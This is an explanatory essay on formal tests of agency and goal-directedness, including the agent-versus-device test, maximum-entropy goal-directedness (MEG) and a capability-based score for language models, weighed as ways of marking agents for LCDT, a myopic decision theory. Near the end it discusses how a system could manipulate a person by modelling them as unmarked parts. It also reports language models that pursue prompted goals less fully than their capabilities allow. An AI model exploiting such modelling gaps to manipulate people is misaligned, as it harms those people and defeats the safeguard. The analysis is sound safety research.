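Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, similarly use probability to decide whether something is an agent at all. They begin with Dennett's contrast between predicting a system's behavior from its workings and from its goals, and turn the two approaches into rival hypotheses about a sequence of inputs and outputs. A device is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to a probability for each next output. An agent is a utility function together with the assumption that the system chooses its outputs to achieve high utility.

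There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so each hypothesis is a weighted average over its members. Let M_d be the probability that the average device would have produced the observed outputs, given the inputs, and let M_g be the same for the average agent. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume what they call an ε-greedy policy, in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so nobody has to say in advance how competent the agent is. Suppose a system makes ten moves with four options each time, exactly one of which is best for some goal. If it picks the best option every time, the sequence has a probability of 1/11 on the assumption that the system pursues that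 goal. If it picks the best option eight times, the probability is 1/4,455. Purely random choice would give either sequence a probability of about one in a million.

The weights within each average are harder to justify. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. But a long enough device program can include a planner and a goal, so anything that looks like an agent also has a device description that is longer by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well, which lowers the weight of such programs. This penalty doesn't count the agent hypothesis's planning time, however, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals and give 2^(−2ℓ) only as an example, although the choice of penalty affects which systems count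 as agents.

They accept that the answer depends on the observer, and their subtitle calls it a "relative" definition of agency. Some cases are still fairly clear. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is on the "knife edge" between device and agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that picks moves directly from the position. Describing how the network works would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

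### The gridworld results

Orseau and colleagues try a simplified version of the test on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along paths that the experimenter chooses. Modelled as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules without noise. Modelled as an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons.

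The table gives the cost of each path under each hypothesis, in nats. A nat is the unit of information when natural logarithms are used, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 of them. A cost of 18 nats means that the hypothesis gave the path a probability of e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million, so the hypothesis with the lower cost explains the path better. The odds in the last column follow from the two costs. (For the path along the walls, the paper also prints a relative cost of 17.24 nats, which doesn't match the two costs it reports.)

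| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
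| The same path, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

One triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would be enough, yet the odds that it is an agent are about a hundred times higher than for the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon. Its path gives the observer more evidence because it is longer and harder to explain as a reaction to nearby walls, although the triangle is not a better agent. The posterior measures confidence that a system is an agent, and the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of the evidence, but neither measures how much agency the system has.

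The result depends heavily on which agents the observer allows for, as the two rows for the change of goal show. If the observer assumes that agents have fixed goals, the triangle is almost certainly a device, but if agents may occasionally switch goals, the same path makes it almost certainly an agent. Orseau and colleagues have good reason to allow switching, since people often change their minds partway. But an observer who hadn't considered it would have been extremely confident in the wrong answer.

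The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, mainly because the test allows only two options, agent or device. Of the two, the device average fits random moves slightly better. MEG uses random behaviour as its baseline, so it treats this case differently.

### Where each test goes wrong

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to comparing agents with devices. The first is that the comparison doesn't work when a system has very few possible behaviours. A description of a single yes-or-no choice is already about as short as it can be, so describing the choice by its goal doesn't make the description shorter.

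Applying the gridworld formulas to a simple case supports this, though neither paper does the calculation. Suppose a system always faces the same situation, has two options, and picks the same one T times in a row. The device average gives this sequence a probability of 1/(T + 1). If the candidate goals are to want one option or to want the other, the agent average is also exactly 1/(T + 1), so the probability that the system is an agent stays at one half however long anyone watches. More varied situations help distinguish agents from devices, but slowly. If a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes to it ten times out of ten on each side, the odds that it is an agent are still only about 6 to 1. The agents in LCDT's test problems mostly make small choices of this kind, such as whether to open a door, so the objection matters here.

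The second objection is that the comparison uses only what a system actually did. The rock in the pipe does exactly what something trying to stop the water would do, so the test may classify it as an agent. The T-maze supports this objection. The system that followed the floor reached the pill almost every time in the mazes it had trained on, so pill-seeking would have explained its behaviour there well. Only moving the pill showed that this explanation was wrong. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in MEG and suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

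The frozen Go network is a problem for the adaptation test instead. If someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing for territory, so by this test it isn't an agent on its own. Orseau and colleagues describe it as wanting to win, which is more useful for LCDT because a player that ignores rule changes can still fall into a trap.

MacDermott and colleagues object to the adaptation test on different grounds, although MacDermott and Everitt also helped to write *Discovering Agents*, which proposed it. *Discovering Agents* never says what makes a variable a mechanism, and a modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the model includes these variables and none if it leaves them out. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the modeller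 must include the agent's utility as a variable, whereas in Dennett's account the observer ascribes the utility. They also think a yes-or-no answer fits poorly with Dennett's view that agency is a matter of degree.

The charge of arbitrariness can be partly answered. In a repeated situation, a mechanism variable represents a lasting change that a system can learn about. A model without such variables does not show how the system would respond to such a change, so the algorithm has nothing to test and finds no agent. But LCDT starts from an ordinary causal model, so someone would have to add the mechanism variables and find out how each node responds to them before the algorithm could mark any node as an agent.

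## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MEG scores nodes in an ordinary causal model, without first adding mechanism variables. An observer guesses a node's goal, works out how something pursuing that goal would behave, and checks how much better than chance this predicts what the node does. MacDermott and colleagues, who presented the measure at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, explain it with a mouse and a block of cheese. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where it is and moves towards it or away from it. Unlike in the earlier example, there is no ice, so the mouse gets the cheese whenever it moves towards it. The causal model has three nodes: the cheese's position (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T).

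### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a choice with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has 0.50, and an outcome that is certain has 0. When a node observes something before it chooses, its entropy is the average over the possible observations. When a system makes several decisions, their entropies add up.

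MEG relies on the principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution should assume the most random distribution that fits them, because anything less random adds an assumption without evidence. Suppose we know only that a mouse wants cheese and gets it 80% of the time. The mouse might get the cheese every time it is on the left but only 60% of the time it is on the right, which makes the average entropy 0.34 nats. Or it might get the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, which makes the entropy 0.50 nats. Under the principle, we should assume equal success on both sides, since wanting cheese gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

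### From a goal to a score

Like the agent-or-device test, MEG allows for agents that make mistakes. It covers every level of competence:

1. Choose a utility function for the node. For the mouse, cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1.
2. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain. The mouse can attain anything from −1, by always moving away, to +1, by always moving towards the cheese.
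3. For each of these values, find the policy with the highest entropy that attains it.
4. Use each of the resulting policies to predict the node's behaviour, and keep the one that predicts it best.
5. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability.

As a formula, this is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ], with the maximum over all π* in Π_U

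Here π is the node's actual policy, U is the utility function, Π_U is the set of policies from step 3, and π* is any policy in that set. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the set of direct causes of D (its "parents" in the graph), which the system observes when it decides. π*(D | Pa_D) is the probability that π* gives to the option the system took. dom(D) is the set of available options, and |dom(D)| is their number. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

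Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes lower it sharply. If a prediction gives an option a probability of 0.8 and the node takes that option, the score is −0.22. If the node takes the other option, which had a probability of 0.2, the score is −1.61. A prediction that is certain and right scores 0.

When there is only one decision, the maximum-entropy policies are Boltzmann policies, which choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random, at large positive values it nearly always takes the best option, and at large negative values it nearly always takes the worst.

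Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A Boltzmann policy moves towards it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. This policy matches the mouse exactly, so no other policy can predict it better. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while a uniform guess scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. (The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although the paper labels the matching policy 0.8, which is the probability.) A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

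The score rises slowly at first. By the same formula, a mouse that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.02 nats, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.37. The bacterium that made 60% of its runs towards the sugar would also score 0.02 nats per run. Over a thousand runs it would score about 20 nats, and e²⁰ is roughly the factor of 560 million by which the odds of sugar-seeking grew in that example.

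A node can score low because it acts at random, or because it acts predictably for some reason unrelated to the utility function. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. Assuming that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than chance, so its MEG with respect to cheese is zero.

### Rescaling, and pursuit versus avoidance

MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how far the system pursues any given goal. Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework, the method they adapt, finds only utility functions that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Researchers often put other utility functions into its formula, in effect fixing β at 1, but the result then depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that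 always moves towards the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2. Doubling the utilities makes the mouse look more goal-directed, although its preferences are the same. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling them lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss (this calculation isn't in the paper).

MEG avoids this because β can vary. If the utilities double, halving β gives the same policy. More generally, multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves the set Π_U unchanged.

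The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 nats. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. The unsigned version suits LCDT better, since a person who avoids something is as much an agent as a person who seeks it.

### The range of the score

MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always in Π_U and predicts as well as a uniform guess. It also can't exceed the sum of log |dom(D)| over the system's decisions, because no log-probability is above zero. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one.

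The score is lower when several actions achieve the goal equally well. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions and two of them lead to cheese. The most random policy that always gets the cheese splits its probability evenly between those two, so a mouse that always takes one of them scores log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 nats, half the maximum of 1.39. Its success is weaker evidence of a goal than if only one direction led to cheese, because a mouse moving at random would succeed half the time.

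If a decision has no causal influence on the utility, MEG is zero, because every policy has the same expected utility and the uniform policy is therefore the only member of Π_U. Rajcic and Søgaard find this unsatisfying because, in a grid with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random both score zero, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get. They also suggest that if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, MEG depends on how someone formalises the problem. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero in that case too.

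The zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, though the mouse may still have it. A zero is often harmless for LCDT. If a person's choice doesn't affect the system's objective, the system gains nothing by manipulating that person, whether or not anyone has marked the person's node as an agent.

### Goals along the way

A mouse may want cheese for its own sake or only to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the mouse's goal-directedness score must be at least as high for the cheese as for the relief from hunger. The theorem applies when the decision is connected with the later outcome only through the intermediate variables, which they call "pseudo-terminal goals".

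The proof translates a utility function over the later variable into one over the earlier variable. Suppose relief is worth 1 and no relief is worth 0, and the mouse feels relief 90% of the time with cheese and 20% of the time without. Cheese then gets a utility of 0.9 and no cheese a utility of 0.2. Every policy has the same expected utility as before, so the most random policy at each level of expected utility is also the same. Any prediction that can be made by assuming the later goal can therefore be made by assuming the earlier one.

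An observer therefore doesn't have to follow a system's effects indefinitely to find evidence of a goal. MEG can't determine which of the two goals the mouse has, but applying LCDT only requires determining whether the node is an agent.

### When nobody knows the utility function

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. For example, someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. An observer can also name some target variables and consider every utility function defined on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time still scores 0.19 nats.

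Sometimes the targets must include what the system observes. For example, a robot might always go left or right as instructed, with both instructions equally common. Its score for final position alone is zero, because no preference about that position predicts its moves. If the targets also include the instruction, a utility function that rewards obedience predicts every move, and the score is 0.69 nats. A bad choice of targets can also make almost any behaviour look goal-directed, so the score depends heavily on this choice.

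### Computing MEG

MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which a system makes a series of decisions and each new state depends only on the previous state and action. The first task is to find the most random policies, using a procedure called soft value iteration. It works backwards from the last decision and gives each action a value Q:

Q(d, s) = E[ U + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(d′, s′)) ]

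Here d is the action, s the current state, s′ the next state, and the sum runs over the next actions d′. For the last decision, the term containing this sum is omitted. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(β × Q). This version counts all later actions, giving more weight to better ones, whereas ordinary value iteration counts only the best one.

Suppose a mouse makes two moves and gets cheese worth 1 only if it goes right both times. With β = log 4, after a first move right, another move right has weight e^β = 4 and a move left has weight 1, so the policy goes right again with probability 4/5. After a first move left, both options have weight 1. The weight of a first move is the sum of the weights of the moves that can follow it, which is 4 + 1 = 5 for right and 1 + 1 = 2 for left. The policy therefore goes right first with probability 5/7, and the mouse gets the cheese with probability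 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/7.

The algorithm then raises β if the system gets more utility than the predicted policy and lowers it if the system gets less. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, starting at β = 0 with a step size of 1 gives β values of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching log 2. With a known utility function there is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β rises without limit, but the score still converges to 0.69.

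When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it at the same time, for instance by changing the weights of a neural network. This search can get stuck before it finds the best-fitting utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG. A low score may therefore reflect a failed search, and a designer who relies on it when marking agents for LCDT could miss one.

An observer with a record of past runs can estimate MEG by averaging over those runs instead of over the policy. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased and consistent. It approaches the true value as runs accumulate, but it is too high on average if the observer fits β to the same runs. A mouse that moves at random has a true MEG of zero, yet a short calculation shows that the estimate from ten runs averages about 0.05 nats. With a low threshold and sparse data, the observer could mistake a non-agent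 for an agent.

The observer also needs to know what would happen under policies the system doesn't follow, so a record of behaviour alone isn't enough. An accurate causal model can supply this information, and LCDT already requires one, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square upward. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. When the utility function was unknown, the researchers searched over functions of the agent's position, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

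The first experiment used ε-greedy policies, which act randomly with probability ε and otherwise take the best action. The scores are in nats, and the unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs of the search.

| ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
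| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The known-utility score rises slightly at ε = 0.9, which could mean that this policy does slightly worse than random, since MEG also counts avoiding utility as goal-directed. The paper doesn't discuss this rise.

The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1 the agent still usually takes the best action, yet using the actual reward as its utility function gives only 2.4 nats. Known-utility MEG in a Markov decision process depends on the policy only through its expected utility, because the average log-probability is β times that utility minus a term that is the same for every policy. The low value is probably due to random steps beside the cliff, which greatly reduce expected utility. An agent that maximised the reward and allowed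 for its random steps would keep further away. The neural network can learn a utility function that gives the cliff less weight and so predicts the agent's route better.

In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four.

| Length of goal region | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
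| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. This holds up to three goal squares, but the score rises slightly at four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. Its behavior therefore fits the goal of reaching only those squares, and fewer policies do well at that goal.

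The first row also shows that the search's score is only a lower bound. If the network can represent the true utility function, a search over all utility functions should score at least as high as the true one, but the search averages 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the true function. The shortfall is modest in a grid of forty squares, and nobody knows how large it would be for a person or a modern AI system.

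The unknown-utility version of the measure is more useful for deciding which nodes to mark as agents, because a designer rarely knows a node's utility function. An agent with an easily satisfied goal could score low on the known-utility version even if it pursued that goal perfectly.

### Models with several agents

LCDT's models contain at least two agents, the system and someone it might influence. Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG assumes a single agent in an otherwise random environment. They imagine two mice that move at the same time, each responding to the other's decision. The graph then contains a loop, which an ordinary causal model doesn't allow. Solving the problem as a game becomes rapidly harder as the number of possible decisions grows.

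This is a serious problem for predicting what the mice will do from their goals alone, but less serious for scoring a node in a model that already gives every node a probability rule. The observer can score one mouse at a time by holding the other mouse's rule fixed and treating it as part of the environment. But the score depends on the model's accuracy, and a model without loops may misrepresent two agents who continually react to each other.

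### Work since 2024

MacDermott and colleagues did not extend MEG to data from interventions and left this for future work. No such extension appears to have been published by October 2026.

In the T-maze experiment's training mazes, the system that followed the floor reached the pill about 99% of the time. If its turn is treated as a single choice, this success rate gives it a MEG of about 0.64 nats towards the pill. Once the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, its score would fall to almost zero, while the system that followed the pill would score about 0.67.

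A high MEG score in familiar circumstances can't guarantee accurate predictions under interventions that haven't been observed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent might do in an unseen environment, assuming that a model of the world guides its behaviour. These bounds limit what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone.

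*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly tests predictions in new situations. The study trains 12 agents to navigate to one kind of coloured shape, and another 96 on two kinds in succession. It then offers them unfamiliar pairs of objects and fits the utilities in a Boltzmann model, the same kind of policy that MEG uses, to their choices in some of the pairs. Unlike MEG, it then checks whether the model predicts which object an agent will choose more often in the pairs left out of the fitting.

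*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates trying from succeeding by comparing a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it used its capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. A mouse whose poor sense of smell limits it to 80% success would score 1 if it did its best, but its MEG would be only 0.19 nats if the causal model left out the smell. The capability measure requires a known task and a separate estimate of the relevant capabilities, which a designer won't have for every node.

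Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also worry that failure may reflect inability rather than the absence of a goal. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate grids. It chose the best action less often as the grids grew larger and had more walls. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. If this is treated as a single choice between paths, it corresponds to about 0.06 nats of MEG towards the key, though the paper doesn't include this calculation.

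Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small models that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal, as well as some of the agent's planned moves. MacDermott and colleagues had similarly proposed using a network's hidden states as the inputs to MEG's utility function. Such evidence could help identify a goal that behaviour leaves ambiguous, but only for nodes whose internals a designer can inspect.

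## How the score depends on the way the model is drawn

Two people can draw different causal models of the same mouse and get different MEG scores for it. They may choose different targets, list different options, or divide the mouse into different nodes. Each of these choices can move the mouse's node across a threshold and so change how an LCDT system treats it. Most of the figures below are short calculations from MEG's definition, not published results.

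### What the goal is supposed to be about

A mouse that always goes left has a MEG of zero towards cheese. If the target is the mouse's own move instead, a preference for going left predicts every move, and the score is 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, given a rich enough class of utility functions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. (If the policy reacts to what the system observes, the targets must also include the observation.) They therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. A model that always picks the most likely token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score log 50,000, or 10.8 nats, on every token, whatever the text was about.

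To avoid this, they leave the system's actions out of the targets. That doesn't help if another variable records the action. For example, the mouse that always goes left ends up on the left, so a score based on its final position is 0.69 again.

Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. If a modeller gives the lectern two options, staying and moving, and it always stays, a desire to stay put predicts its behaviour perfectly, and the lectern also scores 0.69. Dennett excludes the lectern because the desire adds nothing to what we could already predict. MEG can't exclude it for that reason, because MEG compares the prediction with a random guess, not with the best prediction available by other means.

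The score also depends on how detailed the target is. The mouse with four directions, two of them leading to cheese, scored 0.69 for always taking the same one of those two. If the target is which piece of cheese it gets, and not just whether it gets any, the score is 1.39, because only one of the four directions leads to that piece. Adding detail to a target can never lower the score, since every utility function over the coarse variable is also a utility function over the detailed one.

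Including too many targets can make a lectern count as an agent, while leaving one out can cause a real agent to be missed. Suppose a mouse always goes to water, and the water's position is unrelated to the cheese's. An observer who records only the cheese gives this mouse a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG may be misleadingly low when nobody has thought to measure the real goal.

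### Thermostats, mice and people

A thermostat fits the same kind of diagram as the mouse. The room is too cold or too warm with equal probability, the thermostat turns the heater on or off, and the temperature then moves towards the setting or away from it. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.19 for the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

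The comparison with a person matters more for LCDT. The person who opens the door 90% of the time when the system asks, and 10% of the time otherwise, scores 0.37 if the system asks half the time and the targets include the request. Any threshold low enough to classify this person as an agent also classifies the thermostat as one. An LCDT system would then ignore its influence on the heating, so if it opened a window in winter, it wouldn't expect the heater to come on as a result.

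Dividing each score by its maximum does not change the order, because the two nodes have the same maximum. The thermostat then gets 1.0 and the mouse 0.28. The thermostat scores higher because it is more reliable at its one job, and being able to do other jobs does not raise a node's MEG score.

The number of options also affects the result. For a single decision that either achieves the goal or doesn't, MEG simplifies to

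p × log(p/c) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − c))

where p is how often the node succeeds and c is how often it would succeed by choosing at random. In the mouse's case, c is one half. Now suppose the modeller replaces "away from the cheese" with three separate options, such as away along the wall, away across the middle and back to the nest. The mouse behaves exactly as before and still gets the cheese 80% of the time, but c falls to one quarter and the score rises from 0.19 to 0.67. Dividing by the maximum doesn't cancel the change, because the ratio rises as well, from 0.28 to 0.48.

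A broken device can score higher than a working one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions a thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer could describe the thermostat as having that goal. If its dial has ten positions and the target is the room's temperature, it scores log 10, or 2.30 nats.

| Node | MEG | Maximum | MEG divided by maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
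| Working thermostat, one decision | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Working thermostat, one decision a minute for a day | 998 | 998 | 1.00 |
| Thermostat stuck at 20°, ten positions | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| Person asked to open a door | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Mouse, 80% success, two options | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Same mouse, four options | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the total grows with the number of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues expect this, since a larger decision problem gives more chances to see evidence of a goal. Dividing by the maximum removes the effect when all the decisions are alike, but causes a problem when they differ. If a person makes one deliberate choice and nineteen careless ones, all between two options, the total is still 0.69 but the ratio falls to 0.05.

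A modeller can get a sensible order by giving the people in the model the range of choices they really have, which is rarely only two. Someone who picks the one right action out of a hundred 90% of the time scores 3.8 nats, well above the working thermostat. But LCDT's test problems give people only a few options, and a dial with a hundred positions that is stuck at one of them would still score 4.6 nats, more than the person.

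### Which situations the node meets

MEG averages over the situations a system gets into, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues describe two such policies, which differ in the first state and so spend their time in different states.

Suppose two mice each start at a junction between two corridors. Each corridor has twenty forks, with cheese on one side of every fork. Both mice would always take the side with the cheese in the left corridor and turn at random in the right corridor. They differ only at the junction, where the first mouse always turns left and the second always turns right. The first mouse's score towards cheese is 20 × 0.69 = 13.9 nats, and the second's is zero. The gap grows without limit as the corridors get longer.

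The score can also change when the policy stays the same. Suppose a person opens the door 90% of the time when asked, and leaves it open or shut at random when not asked. If the request comes half the time, the person's score is 0.18. If it comes one time in twenty, the score is 0.018. In an LCDT model, the request is the system's own act, so its frequency comes from the system's prior over its own acts. Whether the person counts as an agent can therefore depend on that prior, which is unsettled.

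### Clumsy agents

An agent that pursues a goal badly gets a low score, but how low depends on how the modeller accounts for the agent's mistakes. The mouse whose poor sense of smell limits it to 80% success scores 0.19 if the model leaves out the smell. If the modeller adds a node for the smell, the score rises to 0.69, because the mouse is then doing the best it can with what it observes.

The score also depends on whether the model separates an action from its result. Suppose a mouse always tries to go towards the cheese, but is on ice that sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. A single node for where the mouse goes scores 0.13. If the model has one node for the direction the mouse chooses and another for where it ends up, the choice node scores 0.69.

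Bad planning is harder to draw as a separate node. The capability measure from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* suits such cases better. Its definition is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance)

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now several generations old. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the model that repeated measurements would improve its estimate.

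To measure each model's capabilities, the researchers tested it on the parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it believed to be tallest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this builder's towers average 17 cm, towers of random blocks average 15 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

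Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower. The researchers checked whether the longer text of the larger task could explain the decline and concluded that it couldn't.

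The measure is distinct from task success. In one task, language models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them despite random disturbances. No model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got very high scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, yet did no better than the others on the whole task.

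The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and in a similar order in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still performed well below what its capabilities allowed.

The method assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. If a model doesn't make a full effort on the small tasks either, the researchers will underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also measures only how fully the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing some other goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

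If we used this measure to identify agents, it would solve the problem of the clumsy mouse but not that of the thermostat. A thermostat always uses the one capability it has, so it would score 1, while a bored person would score lower. The measure was designed to compare language models on a known task, and it sets no minimum capability for an agent.

### One person or many nodes

A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* described how LCDT's guarantees could fail when the model breaks a person down into unmarked parts. A system might accept that it can never influence an agent, yet notice that certain inputs to a "biological neural net" produce the results it wants. LCDT's proponents replied that the model should keep track of having split up an agent and still treat the whole as beyond its influence. They left open how to do this.

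In the comments, Joe Collman argued that a system can't avoid the problem by simulating people out of harmless parts. If a simulation gives the same output as a person for every input in some range, and the person's behaviour over that range makes them an agent, then the simulation is an agent too. He thought an approximate match would make little difference. Someone could draw the simulation as a group of nodes that aren't individually agents, but they could draw a human the same way. If that doesn't permit a system to manipulate the human, it can't show that the simulation isn't an agent.

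MEG supports Collman's first step because the score depends on a node's policy and surroundings, not on what the node is made of. A perfect simulation of a person therefore gets the same score as the person if it has the same place in the model.

Hubinger replied that the underlying difficulty was how the system should divide its own decision into smaller computations and know which of them to label as agents. He thought every theory based on CDT has trouble working at several levels of detail at once, and he hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical alternative to causal graphs, would help. His account of the problem is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Collman's argument.

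Whether MEG would find an agent among a person's parts depends on how the modeller divides the person. The person who does as asked 90% of the time could be drawn as a chain of ten relays from the ear to the hand, each of which sometimes flips the signal. For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, each relay must be right about 98.9% of the time. Each relay then scores 0.63 nats towards doing as asked, compared with 0.37 for the person as a single node. A threshold of 0.5 therefore misses the person as a single node but counts all ten relays as agents. An LCDT system would cut the arrow from its request to the first relay, so the more detailed model protects the person better in this case.

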